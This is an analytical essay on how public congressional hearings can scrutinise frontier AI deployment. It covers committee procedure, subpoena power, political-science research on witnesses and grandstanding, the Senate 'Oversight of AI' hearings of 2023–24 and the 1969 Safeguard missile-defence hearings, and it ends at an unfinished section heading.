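# Public legislative hearings as scrutiny of frontier AI deployment

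## What is a legislative hearing, and which AI decisions can it reach?

In a legislative hearing, a committee of lawmakers takes testimony from witnesses and questions them. The hearing is public if press and public can attend and the committee publishes a record. Since 2023, committees of the US Congress have used public hearings to question outside experts and the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). These models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or criminal uses. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for someone who wants to break in. Informed people disagree about how such a model will behave once it is in use (technical uncertainty) and about how rival companies and states will respond to it (strategic effects). Whether a hearing can bring any of this into the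 open depends a good deal on the rules of hearings and on which decisions a legislature can influence.

Congress holds four types of hearing, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. A legislative hearing gathers information for a bill, even one not yet written. An oversight hearing examines how the executive branch carries out policy. An investigative hearing usually starts from an allegation of wrongdoing by officials or by private people and companies. Only the Senate holds confirmation hearings, which examine the president's nominees for office.

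The types of hearing overlap, and each chamber has one set of rules for all of them, but the type affects who testifies. An AI company is not part of the executive branch, so a committee that wants to question its chief executive will normally hold a legislative or investigative hearing. An oversight hearing is the natural setting for questioning the head of a government body that tests models. If the president nominates someone new to run that body, senators can get promises from the nominee at the confirmation hearing and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* notes, hold the official to them later.

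### From the chair's idea to the printed record

Within loose limits, the committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, when, and on what subject. In the House, the chair must normally announce the date, place and subject a week ahead. Before that, staff often write the chair a memorandum. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Sachs and Vincent, 1999) lists its contents as the hearing's scope, purpose, possible witnesses and expected outcome. Someone has therefore usually thought about what a hearing should produce before it is announced.

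Witnesses testify only by invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to get a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that they may choose to hear only one side. This choice matters a lot in a technical dispute. If a chair invites three company executives and no independent evaluator (an expert body outside the developer that tests its models), the hearing probably won't reveal much disagreement about the tests.

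In both chambers, if most of a committee's minority members ask before a hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day. The Senate Appropriations Committee is exempt. The Senate rule dates from a 1970 act, and the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) describes it as rarely invoked, because the majority nearly always agrees to invite the minority's witnesses after some negotiation. Even when senators invoke it, the chair still picks the day and decides whether the witnesses sit alone or in a panel.

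A witness before a Senate committee normally files a written statement at least a day ahead and then gives a short spoken version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), House witnesses from outside government must also attach a résumé and list any federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments that relate to the subject and date from the past 36 months. They must also state whether they serve as director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the matter. The rule does not cover ordinary private funding, so a university researcher whose laboratory runs on a grant from an AI company would not have to mention the grant unless she also advises the company.

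Most Senate committees rarely ask for sworn testimony at legislative hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). They do so more often at investigative and confirmation hearings. The chair usually decides whether witnesses must take an oath, and any senator may administer it.

House rules give each committee member five minutes to question a witness, until everyone who wants a turn has had one. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, but several of its committees have adopted the same limit. The parties commonly alternate, with senior members first, or the chair may call on members in the order in which they arrived. A committee of twenty therefore has at most a hundred minutes with a single witness in the first round, split among members who may each have a different subject in mind. This makes it hard to pursue a technical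 point, such as how a company knows that its safety tests would have caught the behaviour it is worried about, because the interesting answers come from the second and third follow-up questions. To allow longer questioning, a House committee may give selected members up to an hour, with equal time for each party, or let staff question a witness for up to an hour in total.

Senators often send further questions in writing after the session. The answers may be included in the printed hearing, together with charts, letters and statements from people who did not appear. A Senate committee must put a recording or transcript of an open hearing online within 21 business days, but the official printed version can take much longer. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), which presents a dataset built from 16,130 hearings with 69,149 witnesses, reports that official transcripts appear between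 two months and two years after the event. A written answer about a model's weaknesses could therefore reach the public after the developer has replaced the model.

### Invitation, subpoena and contempt

Most people invited to testify accept, since a hearing is a chance to publicise their views. But witnesses may decline, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that this is true even of witnesses the minority has chosen. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, declined an invitation in 2026.

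The committee can then issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. Some committees require the chair and the ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party) to agree, others require a majority vote, and a few let the chair act alone in limited circumstances. The Senate Commerce Committee's rules, which include *Rule I—Meetings of the Committee*, require the ranking member's approval but let the chair proceed without it if the ranking member doesn't object within 72 hours, excluding weekends. If the ranking member does object, the full committee can overrule the objection by a vote.

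The Constitution does not mention Congress's power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has treated it as implied by the power to make laws. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund*, the Court said the power to investigate reaches as far as Congress's potential power to legislate and spend. Congress could pass a law about how developers train and release models, so its committees may demand information on the subject from private companies, even if no one has drafted a bill.

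Congress has limited power to enforce a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) explains the two main routes. Under the criminal route, the chamber refers the person to the Justice Department for contempt of Congress. The offence is wilful failure to comply, and the federal appeals court in Washington interprets "wilful" as deliberate, so prosecutors need not prove bad faith. But the Department can decline to prosecute, as it did in 2024 when the House referred the serving attorney general, Merrick Garland. Prosecution also mainly punishes the person and may not produce the testimony. Under the civil route, Congress asks a federal court to order compliance, but the Senate can do this only after a vote of the full chamber.

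Both routes depend on another branch of government. Garvey (2021), testifying to a House committee for the Congressional Research Service, observed that Congress has used either one only infrequently. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that negotiation settles the vast majority of congressional investigations, though a court fight remains possible. In July 2026, the appeals court in Washington reaffirmed the current understanding of these powers in *United States v. Navarro*. The case concerned executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications from Congress, which an AI company cannot make for itself.

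A closer parallel for a reluctant AI executive is Ralph de la Torre, who ran the hospital company Steward Health Care. A Senate committee subpoenaed him on 25 July 2024. His lawyers asked for a postponement, pointing to the company's bankruptcy, and the committee's leaders refused. He did not appear. The committee voted for both criminal and civil action on 19 September, and the full Senate then held him in contempt unanimously. On 30 September he sued the committee, claiming that the subpoena violated his right against self-incrimination. Two months of escalation had given the senators a unanimous vote and a lawsuit, and still no testimony. (He did resign as chief executive the next day, so it would be wrong to conclude that defiance was free.)

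### When a committee may close the doors

Hearings are open unless the committee votes to close them. In the House, members must vote in public, on the ground that the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law-enforcement information, or violate a law or House rule. A committee may also close a hearing for evidence that could defame or incriminate someone. The vote covers the rest of that hearing, and the committee may close one additional day. The committees on appropriations, armed services, homeland security and intelligence may close up to five additional days. Nobody may release the closed testimony without another vote, with a majority of the committee present.

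Senate committees work from a similar list of reasons for closing a hearing. The Commerce Committee's rules allow a closed session to protect trade secrets only if an act of Congress requires the government to keep the information confidential, or if the government obtained it in confidence and must keep it secret to prevent undue harm to the company's competitive position. A developer that would rather not discuss its training methods in front of rivals doesn't qualify. Details of how a model breaks into computer networks might well qualify on national defence grounds. Closed sessions are rare and usually concern national security, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*.

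A closed hearing is still a formal proceeding that requires a vote and, in the Senate, a transcript or recording unless the majority decides otherwise. A closed briefing is less formal. Company staff or officials meet legislators in private, usually with no oath and no published record. The company can go into more detail because competitors are not in the room, but no outside experts are there to point out mistakes.

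Committees can also question a witness privately and at length in a transcribed interview, and they sometimes publish the transcript later. A deposition is similar but taken under oath. Senate Commerce staff may take one at the chair's direction once the ranking member has had 72 hours' notice. Both formats suit a lawyer with many connected questions much better than five-minute turns do.

In an agency review, a government body with its own technical staff examines the system, and sometimes has the legal power to block it. The agency's engineers can run the model themselves, whereas legislators can only ask people about it, in public or in private.

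### What a legislature can block

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to put a model to use inside the company, with selected customers or for the public. The table covers this decision, the earlier decision to train the model and the later decision to withdraw it. It shows who makes each decision and what Congress could do to block training or deployment, or to force withdrawal.

| Decision | Who decides | What Congress could do |
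|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | The developer's leadership, when it commits the chips and the money | Pass a law, for example one that requires a licence above a set amount of computing power |
| Internal use | The developer, often before outsiders know that the model exists | Pass a law that covers models before their release |
| Limited release | The developer, which picks the customers | Pass a law; if the customer is a federal agency, also forbid the spending |
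| General release | The developer | Pass a law that makes release depend on approval |
| Withdrawal | The developer, as long as the model runs on servers it controls | Pass a law that lets an agency or a court order it |

Passing a law is difficult in every row of the table. A bill must pass both chambers and get the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. One committee can start that process but cannot finish it, and a hearing cannot block anything in the table. As of October 2026, Congress has enacted no general licensing law for frontier models, so a developer ordinarily needs no federal permission to train or release one.

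Timing also limits what hearings can do. A committee can ask about a training run or a developer's internal use of a model, since its power to inquire extends as far as its power to legislate. But it first has to know about them, and the developer usually decides when outsiders find out. Some releases also cannot be undone, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy that no later statute can recall.

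A hearing has leverage because legislators can threaten legislation, issue subpoenas and control government spending. Spending power mainly affects government itself. Congress can use a spending act to bar funds for a stated purpose, which could include federal purchases of a particular model, or it could fund more staff for a testing agency. Agencies also tend to heed what appropriators say at hearings, because ignoring them can reduce their funding the following year. This spending power has little direct effect on a developer with few federal contracts.

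That leaves publicity, which Sachs and Vincent treat as a normal purpose of hearings. They remark that public officials often seem more willing to fix a problem once it has been widely publicised. But company executives answer to customers, investors and a board, and it is an open question whether bad publicity from a hearing moves them in the same way.

### Three tests for a hearing

One can ask of any particular hearing whether it revealed something new, whether people understood it correctly, and whether a decision changed.

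"New" means that the fact was not already public, for example in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. A chief executive who repeats a company blog post has revealed nothing new. An admission of ignorance does count, and if a chief scientist concedes under questioning that the company can't explain why a model did something, that may matter more than another benchmark score.

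Checking whether people understood a witness's testimony means comparing what legislators and reporters took from it with what the witness meant and what the technical record supports. For example, if a witness gives a 10 per cent chance of some failure under test conditions, newspapers may report that figure as the chance of the failure happening in the real world.

Whether a hearing changed a decision is the hardest test to apply. A developer that delays a release a week after a hearing may have had other reasons, such as a failed internal test or a worried customer, and it has some incentive to present the delay as a response to the hearing. The timing is therefore weak evidence. Documents or testimony showing that the decision-makers considered the hearing would be much stronger, as would a statute, spending ban or other binding act whose text draws on what the witnesses disclosed.

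## Who gets heard, and what do legislators learn from them?

A committee can learn at a hearing only from the people its chair has invited, and only if its members came to learn. Political scientists disagree about how often members come for that reason. Some hold that committees exist to gather information the rest of the chamber lacks, and that hearings are part of that work. Others think members use hearings mainly to speak to voters. These views imply different witness lists and questions, so researchers can test them against decades of transcripts. Most of those transcripts date from before Congress began questioning frontier AI developers.

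### Information or message

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, formalized the informational account. In their model, a legislature must choose a policy without knowing its exact effects. It can refer the question to a committee, whose members may spend time and effort finding out. The rest of the legislature sees whether the committee did this work but not what it learned. The committee then proposes a bill.

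When the committee and the full chamber want somewhat different things, members outside the committee know that it may have shaded the bill to suit itself, so they discount its advice and amend the bill. The committee foresees that its expertise will count for little and often doesn't acquire any, so the chamber votes uninformed. Gilligan and Krehbiel show that the chamber can often do better by giving up its right to amend. If the chamber must accept or reject the bill as written, the committee has more influence over the result and so more reason to learn. This works as long as the two sides don't want very different things and expertise isn't too hard to acquire. Making expertise easier to acquire also helps, because the committee then gathers more of it.

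This model has no witnesses, since the committee learns the truth by spending resources. *Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) adds a hearing. Committee members often don't seem persuaded by anything they hear, but the paper suggests that the hearing may still inform the floor (the full chamber, which votes on the committee's bill).

Suppose that most members of a committee want to restrict AI companies whatever the evidence. Colleagues learn nothing from their speeches, because they would say the same things anyway. But a hearing takes up time and staff, and a witness may say something that damages the committee's case. A committee is more willing to accept this if it expects the evidence to go its way, so colleagues can learn something from its decision to hold a hearing. Diermeier and Feddersen conclude that even extreme committees can pass on useful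 information, provided that hearings use up resources and are themselves somewhat informative.

The rival account focuses on what members gain from publicity. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, accepts that committees sometimes collect information, but argues that members also grandstand, using hearings to frame an issue or a party for the public. She scored the statements of House members between 1997 and 2016 by how strongly they conveyed a political message. Low-scoring statements were mostly procedural remarks and requests for information. In her account, members turn to grandstanding when they have little power over legislation. This is plausible, since a junior member of the minority who can't get a bill onto the agenda can still get a clip onto the evening news.

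Messaging in hearings also seems to help members win votes. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023), a later study of House hearings from the same years, found that members who did more of it went on to win a higher share of the vote.

Chairs can grandstand through their choice of witnesses. Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (2017) drops the assumption that committee members share the same preferences. In its model, the chair has some control over the witness list, and political posturing means inviting an advocate to testify. Whether a committee holds an informative hearing depends on how much its members disagree, how much they gain from posturing, how much control the chair has, and what the body that makes the final decision wants.

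Park's findings on votes create a problem for Diermeier and Feddersen's argument that a hearing sends colleagues a signal because holding one is a burden. If members gain votes by scolding a famous AI executive on camera, those votes may offset the burden, and colleagues should infer very little from the fact that the hearing took place. They should infer more from a hearing with software-testing specialists, which wins nobody any votes.

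But a hostile hearing can still be informative. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff judge exchanges between legislators and witnesses for both information and confrontation. Members of the president's party were less confrontational, but they drew out as much information as other members. In *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings*, Napolio and Rezaee (2023) argue that ideologically extreme members have the strongest incentive to do oversight, including serious oversight. A senator who shouts at an AI company's chief executive may also have read the company's safety documents.

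The balance differs by subject too. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) coded nearly 22,000 hearings held between 1971 and 2010 and found that committees' success in obtaining "good" information fell quickly in some policy areas and much less in others. An average over all hearings is therefore only a rough guide to AI hearings.

### Sixty years of witness lists

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, has the largest collection of witness lists. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, and sorts them into 18 types by affiliation. Federal agency officials are the largest group at 25 per cent. State and local governments supply 10.6 per cent, Congress itself (including its support agencies) 9.8, membership associations 9.4, corporations 8.9, think tanks and universities 8.5, nonprofits 7.5 and trade associations 6.5.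 Labour unions account for 2.3 per cent and unaffiliated citizens for 2.8.

Researchers' share has crept up over time, but committees now hear far fewer people in total. The House had 29,665 witnesses in the two-year Congress that began in 1977, and by the end of the period Congress was hearing about a fifth as many witnesses as at its peak. (The last two years are incomplete, so the true fall is probably a little smaller.)

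Ban and colleagues also tried to measure what witnesses contribute. They call testimony analytical if it makes falsifiable claims about policy, rather than telling a personal story or stating a value. Because there was too much testimony to read by hand, they listed 134 word stems and symbols that tend to appear in analytical speech, such as "data", "estim", "caus" and the percentage sign, and calculated the share of each witness's testimony that consisted of them. This analysis covers House hearings from 1997 to 2016.

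Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while unaffiliated citizens and witnesses from religious bodies scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words. In *Hearings on the Hill*, their book on the same data, Ban, Park and You add that testimony becomes less analytical as a committee grows more polarised and more analytical when more members attend and speak.

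To check how far the word count can be trusted, two research assistants compared pairs of paragraphs drawn from a sample of 100 and picked the more analytical one each time. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.6 with the word count, which is respectable for comparing large groups but poor for judging any single witness. For example, one of the highest-scoring remarks in the whole collection is "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs", in which the witness is only asking what the question meant.

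The measure has a more serious problem for AI hearings because its list of stems includes "risk", "test", "research", "technolog" and "improv". An executive who says that the company's research and testing show an improvement in risk will score very well, whether or not it is true. The measure picks up whether a witness talks in a checkable way, so someone still has to check the claims.

### When committees look for experts

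Ban and colleagues argue that committees look for analytical witnesses when their party interests allow it. They tested this on House hearings about legislation, comparing those tied to a specific bill with those that were not.

When there was no bill, committees gave a larger share of witness seats to federal officials, researchers and corporations. When there was a bill, they called more witnesses, of more varied types, and gave a larger share of seats to unions, trade associations and membership groups. The paper's explanation is that a chair without a bill has no public position to defend yet and is freer to explore, whereas a committee with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it and to build a case.

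The difference lies in whom committees invite, because a given type of witness is no more analytical in hearings without a bill. If anything, the same type of witness uses about one more keyword per testimony in hearings on a bill, but this may mean nothing because the keyword list includes "bill", "law" and "legisl".

Early hearings on a new technology usually have no bill attached, which may help hearings on frontier AI attract better witnesses. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), a summary of research by Park and two co-authors, reports that members grandstand more in hearings about a problem than in hearings about solutions or about how a programme is running, and that minority members grandstand more than majority members. An exploratory hearing on the dangers of a new AI model is a hearing about a problem, so members may ask worse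 questions even if the witnesses are better. The two studies divide hearings slightly differently, however, because a hearing about a problem can have a bill attached. The summary also warns that the politics of technology may be changing as arguments over online speech and recommendation algorithms become more prominent.

When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of witnesses from federal agencies is 2.6 percentage points lower, a modest drop of about 7.5 per cent from its usual level. Committees instead hear from more researchers, whose share rises by two points (more than a fifth of its usual level), and more witnesses from within Congress, whose share rises by about one point. Nearly all of the drop in agency witnesses occurs on subjects that the president talks about often in State of the Union addresses.

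Ban and colleagues interpret this as committees excluding experts who answer to the other party's president. In an AI hearing, the swap could help or hinder scrutiny. A university computer scientist may speak more freely about a model's weaknesses than an official whose department has just bought it, but the official may have seen classified test results that are unavailable to professors.

### After Congress closed its technology office

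In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study new technologies for it. Committees, though not individual members, could request reports. OTA staff also helped committees make sense of scientific research and sort out disagreements among experts. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House eliminated the OTA's funding as part of a programme to shrink government.

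Ban and colleagues tested whether committees that had lost their in-house experts invited more outside ones. Using a difference-in-differences design, they measured how much the witness lists of committees that had depended on the OTA changed after 1995, then subtracted the change in the other committees' lists over the same years. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all committees alike. Committees had varied widely in how much they used the office. Between 1990 and 1995 the House Small Business Committee requested one report, while the researchers count 55 for the two heaviest users, Energy and Commerce and the committee on science, space and technology.

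Those two committees invited fewer researchers after the closure. Researchers had made up 7.3 per cent of their witnesses before it, and that share fell by at least 24 per cent, or nearly two percentage points. The decline persisted in the following Congresses, whereas the total number of witnesses fell but soon recovered. In the years before 1995, the two committees had shown no separate trend.

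The likely reason is that finding an expert takes expertise. A committee clerk who wants someone to explain a new technology must know which specialists are reliable, which of them disagree, and what they disagree about. OTA staff knew these things. The House also cut committee staff in 1995, which left fewer people who might have taken over the search. The chair of the House science committee said in 2019 that "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA". The result also fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, in which committees gather less information when it becomes harder to get.

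The evidence is weaker than the design suggests because the affected group is only two committees. Anything else that happened to those two in 1995, such as the arrival of a new chair who preferred different witnesses, would look like an effect of the closure. The staff cuts hit every committee, so the subtraction should remove their general effect, but the cuts may have most affected the committees with the most technical work. It is reasonable to believe that the closure reduced the number of scientists these committees heard, but the figure of 24 per cent is less certain.

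### Can you tell the party from the question?

Researchers can use the transcripts assembled by Rudra and colleagues, which run from 2003 to early 2022, to study the questions as well as the witnesses. Democrats and Republicans facing the same witness should sound fairly alike if they ask questions to get information, but a reader should be able to guess a member's party from the questions if they ask them to send a party message.

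Rudra and colleagues trained a language model to guess a questioner's party from the text of the question alone. It was right 59 per cent of the time, slightly better than the roughly 52 per cent it would have achieved by always guessing the party that asked more questions. When the researchers left speakers' names in the text, accuracy rose to 92 per cent, because the model had learned to associate politicians' names with their parties. Answers gave even less indication of party than questions did.

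The model's advantage over the simple guess varied widely by committee. It was almost 11 points for the two Veterans' Affairs committees, nearly 10 for House Energy and Commerce, about 7 for the Judiciary committees, and less than half a point for the Senate Commerce Committee. Hearings to authorise programmes showed almost no party difference, while general and oversight hearings showed more.

This only weakly supports the party-message account, but a low score doesn't show that the informational account is right. The House committee responsible for government oversight is famously combative, yet the model gained only about two points there. Rudra and colleagues suggest that both parties attack in the same style and differ mainly in whom they attack. Members of either party can ask an accusatory question such as "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?" The same may hold for hearings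 with technology companies. If Democrats and Republicans both berate a chief executive, their questions will be hard to tell apart, and the hearing may look bipartisan and serious in the data even if it was neither.

### The Senate's AI hearings of 2023–24

None of these datasets covers the hearings on frontier AI. Ban, Park and You have since extended their witness list to 2022 for *Scientists in Congress*, a study of how legislators treat scientists, but its transcripts end in 2018. In a much smaller study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024 under the title "Oversight of AI". The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes (faked audio and video of candidates) and the views of industry insiders, and produced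 about 15 hours of testimony.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's counts are inconsistent. Leach gives the total as 21 people in one place but elsewhere reports that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. The appendix lists 21 people, with eight labelled simply as technology industry, three as industry together with academia or research, and two as former industry. Industry's share of that list is therefore 38 per cent if only the first group is counted and 62 per cent if all three are.

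Sorting the 21 people in the appendix into Ban and colleagues' categories gives a rough comparison with the usual mix of witnesses. A witness with two affiliations appears under the one Leach lists as current.

| Witness type | All hearings, 1960–2018 (Ban and colleagues) | Six Senate AI hearings, 2023–24 (Leach's list) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25% | 0 of 21 |
| Corporations | 9% | 9 of 21 (43%) |
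| Think tanks and universities | 8% | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Trade associations | 6% | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| State and local government | 11% | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 41% | 2 of 21 (10%), both former employees of AI companies |

Companies were heavily over-represented, as Leach argues, but researchers were too, by almost as much. Most notably, the subcommittee heard nobody from a federal agency, although officials are the largest group of witnesses in Congress and among the most analytical. The senators therefore had to weigh the companies' claims without testimony from a government engineer. Officials may have been absent because no agency licensed these models, so there was no obvious person to call. Party rivalry doesn't explain their absence, since Democrats ran both the subcommittee and the executive branch.

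Leach then grouped passages of testimony, each one to six lines long, by recurring idea and found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values. Leach also claims that senators often repeated the industry's promises without the qualifications. This is the most important claim for judging hearings because it bears directly on whether people understood the testimony.

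Leach's clearest example concerns Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that would "one day" help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do this yet. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said that there "are enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example, without the qualifier "one day". But his list also included screening X-rays, which was already a real use.

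The other quotation offered for the same point is less convincing because it includes qualifications. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that he had "heard of the potential" of AI and that drug companies "could use" it to find new treatments. Leach gives examples but no count, so it is impossible to say how often senators dropped or kept caveats.

The direction of influence is uncertain too. Leach presents these ideas as supplied by industry witnesses and taken up by senators. One piece of evidence is that William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, and Senator Cory Booker both described AI as a genie out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, and both may have been repeating a cliché. The boldest promise also came from an academic rather than a company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California,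 Berkeley, put the cash value of human-level AI at no less than 14 quadrillion dollars, if anyone succeeds in building it.

Leach is a critic of the industry who holds that AI models copy and predict without learning or understanding anything. A single author with a strong view can still find real patterns through coding, and researchers often first notice patterns this way. But a reader who thought the benefits were likely might have coded many of the same passages as plain statements of fact. The study is best read as a good reason to compare senators' words with witnesses' words systematically, which someone could now do for all the AI hearings.

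Blumenthal thought he had learned a great deal. At a September 2023 hearing, which Ban, Park and You quote in *Hearings on the Hill*, he said he could go through his proposed framework for AI law and tie its parts to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Altman had by then proposed that the government license the most capable models. This is close to ideal under the informational account, since a legislator heard witnesses and changed a draft. Leach would see the same remark as evidence of an industry helping to write its own rules. Both can be true. The remark doesn't show whether the draft improved, which depends on how reliable the witnesses were.

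### What a witness's "safe" is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a witness's reliability matters. A legislator thinks it 30 per cent likely that a new AI system is unsafe. She can hear from a company witness or an independent evaluator, who will each call it either "safe" or "unsafe". The company witness calls 95 per cent of safe systems "safe", but also 80 per cent of unsafe ones. For the evaluator, the figures are 90 per cent and 20 per cent. All four percentages are approximate.

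If 300 of 1,000 such systems are unsafe, the company witness calls 240 of them "safe" (80 per cent), along with 665 of the 700 safe ones. So 240 of the company witness's 905 reassuring testimonies, or about 27 per cent, are about unsafe systems. The evaluator gives 690 reassuring testimonies, 60 about unsafe systems and 630 about safe ones. After hearing one of those, the legislator should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 9 per cent.

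| Witness | Her estimate that the system is unsafe, before testimony | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company witness | 30% | 27% | 63% |
| Independent evaluator | 30% | 9% | 77% |

The company witness has hardly changed her view, even though he is right about safe systems more often than the evaluator is. Testimony is useful to her only if the witness talks differently about safe and unsafe systems, and he calls nearly everything safe. He need not be lying, since he may sincerely trust internal tests that miss most failures.

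Adding company witnesses helps little. If three of them, each relying on separate tests, all say "safe", her estimate falls from 27 to about 20 per cent. If all three rely on the same tests, the second and third tell her nothing new, and her estimate should stay at 27 per cent.

The company witness is much more useful when he admits a problem. He calls only 95 of the 1,000 systems unsafe, but 60 of those are, so when he says a system is unsafe, the legislator should more than double her estimate of the chance that it is, to 63 per cent. This is a reason to spend scarce questioning time on what a company's tests failed to catch, since every company will say it takes safety seriously.

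Suppose the legislator will support a bill for mandatory testing if she thinks the chance of danger is above 15 per cent. She supports it before the hearing, and she will still support it after the company witness testifies, whichever answer he gives. The evaluator's answer can change her vote. If she mistakenly gives the company's "safe" the weight that only the evaluator's deserves, her estimate will drop to 9 per cent when the testimony justified 27, and she will vote against a bill that, by her own standard, she should have supported.

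In practice, a legislator has to estimate these percentages by asking who ran the tests, how often the tests had missed something before, and who paid for them. As the OTA's closure suggests, a committee may also need its own technical staff to know which evaluator to invite.

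## Did the 1969 missile-defence hearings expose what was uncertain?

In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted money to deploy Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system whose radars, computers and interceptors would try to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. Officials defended it at public Senate hearings against scientists who had advised earlier presidents on the same weapons. Senators could stop that deployment, whereas the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 had no pending deployment to stop and no witness from a federal agency. The government has since declassified some of what its own advisers wrote during the Safeguard debate, so it is possible to compare the public testimony with private opinion.

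### From Sentinel to Safeguard

In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, gave the Army responsibility for missile defence. Over the next few years the Army developed one design after another, while more and more technical advisers turned against the project. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) reports that President Johnson took up the dispute in January 1967, at a meeting with the military chiefs and all the past and current presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors. He asked whether a nationwide defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether to build it. The experts unanimously said no to both, although a minority favoured a thin defence against China.

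Eight months later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced a thin defence called Sentinel. China did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States, and Doty notes that the government never published its reasoning. Congress approved the first funds with little debate. Then the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other large cities, and citizens' groups formed to stop it. Scientists who had left the government after failing to block the system there joined these groups.

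On 14 March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. The weapons were essentially the same, but their main purpose was now to protect the 1,000 Minuteman nuclear missiles in their underground silos, so that enough would survive a Soviet first strike to retaliate. Phase I would defend two Minuteman fields, in North Dakota and Montana. A full system of 12 sites would also protect bombers and Washington, and give the whole country some cover against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

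A long-range radar would detect warheads as they came over the horizon and predict their paths. A second radar, at the missile site, would then guide two layers of interceptors towards them. The long-range Spartan would explode above the atmosphere, and the much faster Sprint would go after any warheads that got through.

Congress had more power over Safeguard than it has over a frontier AI model, because the Army depended on Congress for money. The deployment was part of the bill authorising military procurement for the coming year, so opponents could try to stop it with an amendment instead of a new law that might face a veto. They needed a Senate majority to pass the amendment and then had to keep it in the bill during negotiations with the House.

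### Who testified, and what they could say

A disarmament subcommittee under Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee was the first to hold hearings. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Strategic and foreign policy implications of ABM systems* (1969) covers the subcommittee's sessions on 6, 11, 13, 21, 26 and 28 March. Nixon announced Safeguard between the third and fourth sessions, so the early witnesses were discussing a system whose purpose was about to change. They included the physicist Hans Bethe and two of President Eisenhower's science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky. Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, put the administration's case on 21 March.

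The Armed Services Committee, which wrote the procurement bill, held its own hearings from March to June. Its witnesses included two academics, Albert Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, and George Rathjens, who opposed it. They would spend the next two years arguing over one calculation. House appropriators, who controlled the spending, heard officials in May and critics in June.

The Pentagon had better access to classified information than the system's critics. Laird, his deputy David Packard and John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had the latest intelligence and test results, and their department decided how much of this to release. Many of the leading critics were former officials who knew how such weapons worked, but they could not use classified figures in public, and some of what they knew was out of date. The printed record omits parts of even the officials' testimony.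 The record of a later Safeguard hearing, for example, leaves out the distance at which Foster said the long-range radar would detect a warhead.

Some people with current access stayed out of the public argument. The physicist Richard Garwin sat on both the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Defense Science Board in 1969, but by his own account took no public part in the Safeguard dispute. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, Garwin (1972) disclosed that Foster had given the Foreign Relations Committee a false account of how the decision was made. Foster had said that he discussed Safeguard with the science advisers beforehand, but Garwin writes that Foster first brought it to them on 17 March, three days after Nixon's announcement. Garwin was a critic of the system, but he was also a member of the advisory committee, and he gives exact dates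 that others could check. A senator without a source on that committee had little chance of catching the error.

Another weakness, according to Doty, was that no expert was neutral by 1969. Members with strong views influenced the choice of witnesses, which left little room for less partisan testimony. Committee staff could organise useful hearings on ordinary bills but, in his judgement, could not deal adequately with the technical side of this one.

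Even so, the hearings were unusual for their time. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective on the dispute, calls the 1969 debate the first in which the public saw the technological arguments about such a decision fully explored. Garwin and Bethe had explained several of those arguments in *Scientific American* a year earlier, but the secretary of defence didn't have to appear in person to answer a magazine article.

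### Would the system work?

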